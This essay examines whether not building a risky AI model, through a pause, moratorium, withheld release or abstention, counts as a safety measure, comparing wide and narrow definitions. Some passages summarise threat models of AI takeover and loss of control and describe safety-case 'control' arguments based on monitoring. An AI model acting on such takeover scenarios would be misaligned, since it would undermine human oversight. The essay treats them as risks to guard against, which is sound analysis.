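# Does Not Building a Risky Technology Count as a Safety Measure?

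## What the question is and the terms it depends on

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing harm through accidents, misuse or people losing control of very capable systems. Most of this work concerns systems that exist or are in development. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some company executives have also proposed building the most capable systems later, more slowly or not at all. Even people who see the same dangers disagree about whether such a decision is part of safety.

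A developer might expect its next model to be dangerous because tests on the current one suggest that the next could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could release the new model with safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens. It could train the model but not release it, or train it more slowly and use the extra months for safety research. It could also decide not to train it. The filters are plainly a safety measure, but people disagree about whether the decision not to train is one.

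Companies have written similar rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, reproduces the risk tiers in Meta's safety framework. Under the framework, Meta releases a model with mitigations if the risk is moderate, does not release it if the risk is high, and stops development if the risk is critical.

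The question became practical on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff explained that they were not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on the market, and they suggested setting the limit by the amount of computation in a training run.

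The laboratories were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, under outside audit, so that systems that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter can therefore be read as treating the pause either as a safety measure in itself or as time to produce safety measures. This distinction had few commercial consequences while the companies kept racing, but in September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within a single day, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

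### Forms of abstention

Abstention means deciding not to develop a technology, or to stop developing it, temporarily or permanently. Its forms differ mainly in how they end. Renunciation is permanent, a moratorium lasts until some condition is met, and a pause is a temporary halt, often with a set end date. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also distinguishes a short pause from a long moratorium by who must take part. The United States could manage a short pause alone, because most development of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached) happens there. A long moratorium would need worldwide enforcement, and it could end once humanity had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe.

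Ordinary usage is looser than the definitions above. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence. Under those definitions it is a moratorium, because it could be lifted once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safeguards can keep up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) gives a reason not to treat pacing as a milder form of pause. Gan divides the danger of catastrophe into two parts. "State hazard" comes from models that already exist, and it accumulates every month they remain in use. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, regardless of speed. A pause adds no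 step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to accumulate. Slower training spreads the same steps over more months, so the total step hazard is unchanged and state hazard has longer to accumulate, unless the developer uses the time to learn how to reduce both.

If the monthly hazards over a period add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. Suppose that existing models carry a hazard of 0.01 a month, a figure chosen only for illustration. Over a year in which nobody trains a new model, *H* is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. Whatever the figure, not building the next model does not by itself reduce the risk from models that already exist.

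Gan also models two kinds of pause. In the first, all of the laboratory's computing power goes to serving customers, so safety research stops too. In the second, the computing power that capability research gives up goes to safety research. Only the second kind leaves the laboratory with more protection against the model it trains next, which lends some support to the view that a pause is distinct from the safety work done during it.

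Withheld release, in which a developer trains a model but keeps it, often appears in the same lists. The developer abstains from selling or publishing the model, but still builds it. The weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) exist, so a thief can steal them and the company's own staff can use the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the question was never only whether to build AI but also how, and he puts a developer's willingness to hold a model back under "how". Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers. His classification seems right here, because a company that withholds a finished model is controlling its deployment as tightly as it can.

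### Deployment controls and development safeguards

A large part of what safety researchers do is neither abstaining from building a technology nor controlling its deployment, though the choice is commonly framed as one between those two.

Deployment controls are limits on how a finished system is released or used, such as content filters, restricted access, and monitoring users for signs of malicious intent. Development safeguards are precautions a developer takes while building the system. Bengio and colleagues describe several: removing harmful material from the training data, rewarding the model for answers that human raters prefer, training it on inputs designed to make it fail, and using algorithms to suppress dangerous knowledge it has already learned. Testing the system before release and protecting its weights against theft are also development safeguards.

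Whether a precaution works can depend on the stage at which it is applied. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, and the developer can no longer filter the requests it receives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes careful filtering of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from such a model after release.

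There are two rival definitions of a safety measure. The wide definition includes anything people do, or deliberately do not do, to reduce harm from a technology. The narrow definition includes only measures applied to a system that somebody is building or using. A strict version of the narrow definition includes only deployment controls, while a looser version also includes development safeguards. The developer's four options fall under these definitions as follows.

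| Option | Wide definition | Narrow definition, looser version | Narrow definition, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with safeguards | Yes | Yes | Only for safeguards on the finished model |
| Train but withhold | Yes | Yes, as a limit on release | Yes, as a limit on release |
| Train more slowly | Yes, if the aim is to reduce harm | Doubtful: the pace applies to a system under construction but need not change it | No |
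| Do not train | Yes, if the aim is to reduce harm | No | No |

Because of the condition about aims, a company that skips a training run because it cannot get the chips has not taken a safety measure, even if the world is safer as a result. The wide definition does not require a measure to succeed, so a useless precaution still counts.

Under the strict version, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens counts as a safety measure, but removing pathogen research from the training data so that the model can answer fewer of those questions does not. Few people who work on safety would accept that, so the looser version is the more serious rival to the wide definition.

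But data filtering is a problem for the looser version as well. A developer that leaves virology out of the training data is choosing not to build a capability. If that omission is a safety measure, one may ask why leaving out the whole model is not one too. A defender of the narrow definition can answer that filtering still leaves a system and changes what that system is like. The dispute is partly about whether this difference is enough to base a definition on.

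### Three senses of "safety"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "safety", which can mean a property of a system, a condition of the world, or a field of work.

Bengio and colleagues define safety as the property of being unlikely to cause harm, through either malicious misuse or malfunction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as an AI system's avoidance of *unintended* harm, and assigns deliberate attacks to security. Someone who accepts the narrower definition would class a filter against would-be poisoners as a security measure, and so would dispute even the easiest of the developer's four options. Both definitions treat safety as a property of a system, so both assume that a system exists.

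A model that hasn't been built is neither safe nor unsafe. If we called it safe because it will never hurt anyone, we would have to say the same of every model that nobody has trained, however reckless its design, and the word would no longer help us tell one design from another. Before training, a developer can sensibly make only conditional claims, such as that the model would be unsafe if it were built. Deciding not to build the model does not change that judgement.

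Safety, as a condition of the world, means that harm is unlikely. A valley with no dam above it is safe from dam failure, even though there is no dam to call safe. Not building a dangerous model can help bring about this condition but cannot guarantee it, because the condition also depends on what everyone else does and on the models that already exist. If a rival trains an equivalent model three months later, the developer's restraint has delayed the risk from such a model by three months.

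The two senses can also differ in the other direction. A developer may make its model safer than any before it while the world becomes more dangerous, for instance because competitors hurry to match the model and skip precautions.

Bengio and colleagues also define a safeguard, as "a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". In a sense, not training a system prevents it from causing harm, because there is then no system to cause it. The definition does not settle whether this counts as a safeguard. Readers who think of safety as a condition of the world will readily accept that it does, while those who think of safety as a property of a system will suspect a play on words.

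AI safety is also a research field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They prefer this definition to one that treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, partly because the engineering definition would exclude work they regard as central, such as theoretical arguments about why intelligent agents might seek power and proposals to license models by the computation used in training. Like the wide definition, theirs depends on purpose. A study of how to verify a pause would easily qualify, but the definition doesn't settle whether the pause itself is a safety measure, because a pause is not a research project.

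Casper and Mindermann set tighter limits on the field. Their agenda covers risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control (which they define as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed) and the resilience of society, but not policy research. Risk assessment informs decisions about development, so abstention would be a choice that decision-makers may make after safety researchers have reported. This seems to fit the narrow definition, but that definition, taken literally, would exclude some of the agenda's own resilience work, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which isn't applied to an AI system. Anyone who wants to exclude abstention from safety therefore needs a better reason than the absence of a system to work on.

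### Classification and merit

Whether not building a risky technology counts as a safety measure is a question of classification. It is independent of whether not building the technology is a good idea, which depends on the effects, the drawbacks and who has the right to decide.

Whether a pause counts as a safety measure is a separate question from whether to support it. Someone may call a pause a safety measure but oppose it because she expects the delay in new medicines to kill more people than the pause would save, or expects a less careful rival to train the model instead. Others may support the pause for reasons they don't consider safety. One reason given in the 2023 letter was that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions of this size. Someone persuaded only by that reason wants the pause for the sake of legitimacy, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that questions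 of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Other supporters may use "safety measure" only for engineering, just as someone can favour closing a coal mine without calling the closure mine safety.

Much of the public argument is only about whether pausing AI development is a good idea, not whether it counts as a safety measure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes safe development is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United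 States is serious about a deal. The two could agree on a definition of a safety measure, wide or narrow, and still disagree about whether to pause.

Whether not building a technology counts as a safety measure matters when someone has to apply a text that uses the term. Suppose a company promises to consider every available safety measure before it trains its next model. Under the wide definition, that promise includes considering not training the model, but under the narrow definition the company can keep it without considering that option.

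## The view that not building is a safety measure

The wide definition is at least ten years old. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) maps how an AI far more intelligent than people could come into being and cause a global catastrophe. Its glossary counts as safety "any measure applied in any way to an AI system" that makes such a catastrophe less likely. The examples include technical measures, such as giving the system harmless goals, and measures that prevent people from launching a "seed AI", a system that could repeatedly improve itself until it surpassed its makers. For instance, a review board could disallow a project, or recommend that the team stop work and that funders stop paying for it.

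The words "to an AI system" don't fit that last example well, because if a board stops a project early enough, there is no system to apply anything to. Barrett and Baum don't discuss this difficulty, and their method makes it look minor. They drew a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace which combinations of events would lead to an accident. In their tree, this kind of catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold: self-improvement can produce a superintelligence, somebody builds the seed AI, containment fails, people fail to make the system's goals safe, the system doesn't make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it.

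Barrett and Baum put no numbers on the tree, but its structure implies that the probability of catastrophe is P(*B*) × P(*F* | *B*), where *B* is the event that somebody builds the system and *F* the event that all the other conditions hold. If, for illustration, the first factor is 0.4 and the second 0.1, the probability is 4 percent, and halving either factor lowers it to 2 percent. Within the model, someone who wants to lower the total therefore has no reason to treat not building a system as different in kind from containing one that has been built. In practice, a single decision can change both factors. If a careful developer withdraws and a careless one takes its place, the chance that somebody builds the system may barely fall, while the chance that the precautions fail rises.

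More recent lists of ways to reduce AI risk also cover decisions about whether to build. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and researchers. It defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", and one of its 23 subcategories consists of protocols and commitments that constrain decisions about developing models and scaling up their capabilities. This supports the wide definition only modestly, because "mitigation" is a looser term than "safety measure" and the subcategory covers rules for deciding, which may not lead anyone to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes mitigation in terms of "controls and countermeasures", which fits a filter better than a decision not to build.

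### Which concept it would be best to have

Barrett and Baum stipulate their definition, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for theirs. Their Safety Conception defines the field as research "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI systems.

They use conceptual engineering, meaning they ask which concept it would be best to have for a given purpose, rather than how people use a term. They say a concept of AI safety has two purposes, to explain what unites the research that people already consider central to the field and to help reduce the harms that AI systems cause. They compare the Safety Conception with two narrower rivals, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

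On the first purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work on detecting unusual inputs has little in common with philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, except that both aim to prevent harm from AI. On the second, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. A community with a narrower definition excludes some projects and experts before asking how much harm they could prevent. The community organised around the Safety Conception ranks every project by how much it is expected to reduce harm. They conclude that any other way of setting priorities would probably reduce harm less, and that people should judge efforts to prevent harm on their merits. They also warn that under the engineering definition a company could claim to be committed to safety while ignoring important non-engineering research.

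They never mention a pause or a moratorium, so extending their argument to abstention is an inference, though a natural one. They fault the narrower conceptions for setting options aside before comparing them with the others, and a list of safety measures that omits abstention does the same.

The inference is weaker than the original argument because Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, not a kind of measure, and the two concepts have different uses. Counting a project as part of a field means it will be considered for funding, but a poor project can still be turned down. Calling something a safety measure may have further consequences, for instance if a company can earn credit for it or use it to fulfill a duty. A concept that works well for allocating research funds could therefore be a poor way to check whether a company has kept its word.

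Their second purpose also depends on how people respond to the word "safety". If the wide definition led engineers to see safety as a campaign against their work and avoid it, the narrow definition might reduce more harm and so be better by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own standard. Their example of three communities is a thought experiment, so we can't learn from it how likely such a reaction would be.

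### The argument from purpose

The core of the case for the wide definition does not depend on conceptual engineering. It goes as follows.

1. What makes something a safety measure is its purpose, which is to reduce harm.
2. A decision not to build a technology can have that purpose.
3. Such a decision then has the feature that makes other things safety measures.
4. Anyone who excludes it therefore needs a further reason.

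The variety of things that people already call safety measures supports the first step. A content filter, a guard at a data centre, a training course for staff and an evacuation plan share no material or mechanism, and the evacuation plan does nothing to the source of the danger. What they most obviously share is their purpose. The second step is hard to deny, whatever one thinks of the results, because the people who signed the 2023 letter wanted a pause largely to prevent harm.

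A critic will probably object to the first step by saying that purpose is necessary but not sufficient, and that a definition based on purpose alone is so broad that it becomes empty. The argument leaves room for this objection, since it concludes only that the burden of proof is on those who deny that not building counts as a safety measure.

Defenders of the narrow definition usually add that a safety measure must act on a system that somebody is building or using. Defenders of the wide definition can answer that this requirement draws an odd distinction. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes "non-development", in which an organisation decides not to build a proposed system, from "abandonment", in which it stops building or using one. Suppose that a developer runs tests halfway through training, finds the results alarming and stops. The developer has acted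 on a partly trained model, so the looser version of the narrow definition can count the stop as a safety measure. If the same developer had foreseen the danger a month earlier and never begun, the narrow definition would not count the decision, even though it would protect people at least as well and leave no partly trained model for someone to steal.

This case shows that the distinction between acting on a system and never starting one does not match how much protection a decision gives. A defender of the narrow definition can fairly reply that most useful definitions have awkward borderline cases.

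### The option that drops out of view

There is also a practical argument that if a checklist of safety measures contains only things one can do to a system, anyone using it has already decided to have the system. The safety review then doesn't cover the decision whether to build, which is the one that could prevent the most harm.

Chappidi and Singh found some evidence of this. They report that very few of researchers' toolkits and frameworks for responsible AI development present dropping the project as an acceptable choice. They cite an earlier finding by Kawakami and colleagues that most toolkits assume someone has already decided to develop the system. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, most of whom reported no particular process for deciding whether to build at all. The practitioners described five systems they thought their organisations should have abandoned but had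 continued to develop. The sample is small, and the survey cannot show that a better checklist would have changed any of those five decisions.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a similar gap among people who worried that AI might cause human extinction. Grace wrote that her part of the AI safety community had historically dismissed or ignored strategies for actively slowing AI down. She thought people there were applying a double standard, because they met enormous difficulties in technical research with enthusiasm but treated the difficulties of slowing down as a reason to stop thinking about it.

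Grace was describing her own experience, and she acknowledged that other parts of the community might differ. Her explanations are also a reason not to blame definitions too much. She mentions fear of losing an arms race, doubts about coordinating the whole world, reluctance to antagonise friends who worked on AI capabilities, and discomfort at seeming to side with the Luddites. People who called a slowdown a safety measure could still have neglected it for any of these reasons. She adds that some versions of the idea received serious attention, "generally under other names", which suggests that labels had some effect on what people were willing to discuss.

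That neglect was over by September 2026, when the heads of the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development. The practical argument now seems stronger for a hospital or city office working through a standard toolkit than for the debate about frontier models, where everyone knows that stopping is an option.

### A halt as the main proposal

Some people who work on AI risk regard stopping as the most important safety proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000, began with technical research on how to give AI systems goals compatible with human interests and started to shift towards policy in 2023. Its Technical Governance Team wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which gives the team's views rather than the whole institute's.

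The team expects AI systems to far surpass human experts in every field, possibly within a few years. Researchers cannot yet inspect or reliably shape the goals that such systems acquire in training, and learning how may take decades. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would probably take control from humanity and cause its extinction, no matter which country built it. Because these systems may arrive long before the necessary safeguards, the team argues that frontier development has to stop until the safeguards exist.

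The team compares this halt with three alternatives: a US government project to win the race, continued light regulation, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as low under the halt, medium under the stand-off and high under the other two. It also concedes that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy". Because political support is lacking, for now it asks for an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous projects worldwide if governments decide to.

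These ratings are the team's judgements, and they assume that alignment is very hard. A reader who expects researchers to solve the problem in time will rate the alternatives differently. If the team is right, though, the narrow definition leaves no safety measure against losing control to a superintelligence, only a decision not to build one. A defender of the wide definition would find this absurd, because the category of things people do to prevent harm would exclude the one thing that works. A defender of the narrow definition can accept the result and still agree that nobody should build the technology, because nobody knows how to make it safe.

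The institute's own documents use the words inconsistently. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. They call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risks of misalignment and AI takeover, but they also write that the treaty would postpone superintelligence until "proper mitigation efforts" are in place, which treats the halt as a way of waiting for mitigations. In the glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the halt lasts as long as is needed "to ensure safety", which makes it sound like a means of achieving safety later. Even committed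 advocates of a halt therefore give the wide definition only partial support.

### Whether safeguards on a model are safety

The strict version of the narrow definition assumes that controls on a finished model are clear examples of safety measures. Singhal (2026) disputes this in *The Conscience Fallacy*, arguing that frontier safety frameworks provide something closer to security than to safety. In these documents, developers set capability thresholds for their own models and say which safeguards they will apply when a model crosses one.

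The argument starts from definitions in other fields. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where society's current values determine what is tolerable. Singhal adds the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users, and never to a single component. Security in computing usually means enforcing a policy. The owner decides which states of a system are permitted, and a security mechanism keeps the system out of all others. The frameworks fit the definition of security better, because the developer writes the thresholds, applies them to the model and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Singhal compares a gun locked in a safe, which is secure, with a society that is safe because its laws, training and norms keep people from shooting one another.

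Singhal accepts that safeguards on models are necessary and leaves open how well they work, but claims that their success should not be called safety. It does not follow that not building is a safety measure, and Singhal does not say that it is. The paper's remedies include rules on training data and stricter liability for developers that keep their methods secret. These apply to companies that continue to build, although Singhal expects the choice between openness and liability to slow them down.

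Still, the argument weakens the narrow definition. If safety depends on whether the total risk to society is tolerable, there is no more reason to call controls on a model safety measures than anything else that lowers the total risk. The argument gives defenders of the wide definition only limited support, however. They count filters and access limits as safety measures because developers adopt them to reduce harm, whereas Singhal would evaluate them as security. Singhal also grants that a security mechanism "contributes to safety without establishing it". One developer's decision not to build a model does the same at best, since other developers may go ahead. Filters and abstention can therefore both be safety measures if a contribution is enough, but neither qualifies if a measure has to establish that the risk is tolerable.

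### Abstention for other reasons

Under the wide definition, which goes by purpose, not building something dangerous isn't a safety measure if the reasons have nothing to do with the danger. A university team that cancels a risky model because a grant runs out has therefore not taken a safety measure, and neither has the company that cannot get chips.

This case is harder to exclude under definitions based on effect. Barrett and Baum define safety by whether a measure reduces the risk, and the lost grant does reduce it. The cancellation is excluded only because the word "measure" suggests that somebody intended the result. Grace's category of "slowing down dangerous AI" is wider and expressly includes a general decline in funding. But a slowdown can happen by accident, so not every slowdown is a safety measure.

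Organisations often seem to drop AI systems before release for reasons that have little to do with preventing harm. Chappidi and Singh surveyed practitioners and collected 17 cases, of which 12 were abandoned systems and five were systems that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns, a category that includes misuse, unsafe use, discrimination and threats to privacy, played a part in only three cases, compared with 14 for development problems such as poor data and nine for a lack of resources. The survey is small, and a search of a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies gave a different result. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems there, and ethical concerns contributed to 81 of them. But the database collects public controversies, and 77 of the 91 systems were already in use.

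Motives can also be mixed. Chappidi and Singh describe Alpaca, a Stanford language model that critics accused of spreading misinformation. When Stanford took it down, a spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining it, but worries about harm may also have moved the team. It seems better to count a decision as a safety measure if preventing harm was among the reasons people acted on. A car maker that fits better brakes partly to sell more cars, for example, has still taken a safety measure. Asking instead whether the team would have kept a harmless model running gives the wrong answer when either reason alone would have been enough, because a team that would have stopped anyway for lack of money may still have acted out of caution.

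Whose purpose we consider also matters. Barrett and Baum's review boards could advise funders to withdraw from a dangerous project. The laboratory would then stop because it could no longer pay its staff, but the withdrawal would be a safety measure because the funder acted to prevent harm. The same is true of a legal ban when the legislature wants to protect the public and the company only wants to avoid a fine. Chappidi and Singh recommend deliberately using cost to influence what organisations build. An organisation that has to write down what it will spend on data and maintenance may give up a system that also carries ethical risks.

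The wide definition lets companies claim undeserved credit, because outsiders cannot easily see their motives. For example, a company that cancels a model because it cannot get enough chips can call the decision caution. A commitment made in advance partly solves this problem by recording the reason before the event. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether they have a policy of pausing development when they cannot control a risk well enough. One developer had clearly promised to do so but received only 25 percent. It could improve by linking the promise to thresholds that would make the decision to pause unambiguous.

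The motive also affects how long the decision not to build lasts. Chappidi and Singh found that organisations often revive systems they have abandoned or suspended, or continue with them elsewhere. Uber, for example, suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to operate in Pittsburgh. Several practitioners in the survey said their organisations would probably return to a project if they had more time or staff. A team that stopped for lack of money has good reason to resume when a new grant arrives, even if the system would be as dangerous as before, while one that stopped because of the danger has reason to wait until it knows how to make the system safer.

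## The view that safety concerns how a system is built and used

Most people who use the narrow definition have never argued for it. They treat safety as a feature of a system, try to improve it, and leave the decision whether to build the system to others. No well-known author seems to have argued that a decision not to build can never be a safety measure. The view is mostly implicit in how people use the word "safety", so the case for it has to be reconstructed from that usage and from arguments about related questions.

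The computer scientist Andrew Ng comes closest to excluding abstention from safety measures. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that could have made developers of large models liable for some of the harm other people did with them. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, so in his view safety is a property of applications, not technologies. In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), Ng proposed replacing the term "AI safety" with "responsible AI", partly because the new term stresses a duty "to avoid building applications that are unsafe or harmful". He therefore treats one kind of abstention as a matter of responsibility rather than safety. But he doesn't say that abstention cannot be a safety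 measure, and he would let governments ban whole classes of applications, such as certain munitions.

### Safety as a property of a system

Lin and colleagues treat safety as a property that a system should keep even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They compare safety researchers to architects, who make sure a building stands up. The comparison helps explain why engineers like this kind of definition, since an architect can make a hospital stronger and an inspector can check the result. Someone who advises the town not to build the hospital may be right, but is not making a building stronger.

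Treating safety as a property of a system also allows comparisons. Lin and colleagues mention a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but vulnerable to hackers, and a medical system that protects its data well but is unsafe because of its biases. Engineers can make these judgments because they have a car or a medical system to examine.

It is less clear where a system ends. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Nancy Leveson's lessons from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex, software-controlled operations. Both treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its social and institutional parts. On similar grounds, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for defining safety mainly in terms of a model's outputs.

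If a system in this broader sense includes the laboratory, its customers and its regulators, then a decision not to add another model is a decision about an existing system, and could count as a safety measure even under the narrow definition. A defender of that definition can reply that the relevant system is one AI product in its surroundings. That boundary is reasonable, but system safety doesn't require it.

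Legal texts have used "safety" for people as well as products. Deepak P. (2024) observes in *AI Safety* that the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act mostly used the word for the safety of natural persons, often next to "health" and "fundamental rights". In a December 2023 press release, the European Parliament wrote of ensuring that AI itself is safe. A press release is weak evidence of a change in the law, but the contrast suggests that "safety" as a property of AI is one of several uses of the word.

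### Safety cases

The safety case is the best example of the narrow definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the classic definition of a safety case, which uses evidence and organised reasoning to show that the system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including cars and healthcare, later adopted them.

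Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. The developer first describes the AI systems it wants to deploy and the setting in which they will operate. It then lists the outcomes it must rule out, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. Next it divides the whole into subsystems and estimates the risk from each, then the risk from their interactions. The developer aims to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1 percent.

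Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could use:

- *Inability:* the systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- *Control:* they could not do so given measures such as monitoring.
- *Trustworthiness:* they could do so, but reliably behave as intended.
- *Deference:* credible AI advisers judge them safe.

An argument from inability needs evidence from tests. Testers choose tasks that a dangerous model would be able to do, train the model to do them, and check that it still fails. A model that nobody has built certainly can't cause a catastrophe, but the argument doesn't apply to it because there is nothing to test. The developer also can't complete the first step, which is to describe what it wants to deploy.

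If a developer cannot make a convincing safety case, it should not deploy the system. Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. On this view, a developer abstains because its safety measures are not good enough, so counting abstention as one of those measures would be confusing.

This is probably the clearest reason for keeping the two apart, but it assumes that safety cases start late. Feakins and colleagues point out that in established industries a safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service. They think a safety case for AI might include managers considering, before development, whether a new architecture would make a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read. A manager who rejects that architecture has decided, as part of the safety work, not to build something. The narrow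 definition can include this decision as long as the developer builds another system instead.

### Safety and function

On this view, things are safe or unsafe for a particular purpose. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the example of a metal rod, which engineers rate for a given load, length of time and temperature range. The rod may pass for one use and fail for another, and passing means something only because the rod could have failed. An unbuilt car can't fail a crash test, so this view doesn't count it as a safe car.

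On this view, a safety measure lets a technology do its job with less harm. Brakes, for example, let people travel at speed and still stop in time. Someone who decides not to build the car gives up the travel, and so avoids the engineer's problem of making it safer without solving it.

The argument is right about the car, but it doesn't settle whether the decision counts as a safety measure. When a town closes an icy bridge, the bridge gets no safer and nobody can cross it, yet the closure is plainly a safety measure. Supporters of the narrow definition can accept this example, because the closure limits the use of a bridge that exists. But then they can't exclude not building a technology on the grounds that it sacrifices the technology's function, since closing the bridge sacrifices its function too.

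Whether not building a technology counts as a safety measure also depends on how we describe its function. If a car is never built, nobody can drive it, but people can still get to work if there is a train. Similarly, a hospital that wants to find tumours in scans may be able to use a small specialised model instead of a more dangerous general-purpose one, keeping the function while avoiding some of the harm.

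The argument is even harder to apply to frontier models because they have no single function. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, with work on frontier models, which considers dangers beyond any one application, such as evading human control. According to the Alignment Forum essay, a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without saying what it is safe for and verifying that it meets a relevant standard. One reader objected that a rod that meets a standard would be just as safe if nobody had written the standard down. That seems right, but if the essay's rule holds, neither unbuilt models nor many of those on the market can be called safe.

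In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without knowing where and how people will use it. A phishing email, for example, may read like an urgent message from a colleague. The harmful part is the page it links to, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. Someone could infer that cancelling a model before it has any particular use does not make any use safer.

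But the same argument leads Narayanan and Kapoor to look for protection mostly outside the model. They say the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. These defences are not applied to an AI system, so the narrow definition, read literally, excludes them. The importance of context is therefore a poor reason for limiting safety measures to what people do to the system.

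### Whether the wide definition is empty

One objection is that if not building a technology counts as a safety measure, every technology has a perfect one. Not making kettles, for example, would prevent all scalds from kettles. Under this wide definition, asking "Is there a safety measure for this?" is pointless, because the answer is always yes. The definition also gives engineers no guidance, because the advice not to build applies equally to kettles, ladders and nuclear reactors.

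The reply is that listing an option does not mean ranking it first. Suppose we use invented figures to score each option by its benefit minus its expected harm.

| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle with automatic cut-off | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| No kettle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI model with safeguard A | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| AI model with safeguard B | 90 | 170 | −80 |
| No AI model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

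Abstention does the least possible harm in both cases, but it is the worse choice for the kettle and the best one for the model. If we left it off the list, we would choose safeguard A and be 50 points worse off than with no model. The zeros for abstention are a simplification, because a rival may build the model anyway. Better figures would change only the ranking, not the reason for including the option.

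The objection also applies to the narrow definition. A filter that refuses every request is a deployment control, and it prevents almost all misuse through the model's ordinary interface. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. People still count content filters as safety measures, even though one could set a filter so strictly that the product became useless. They ask how much protection a filter gives and what is lost by using it, and they can ask the same about abstention.

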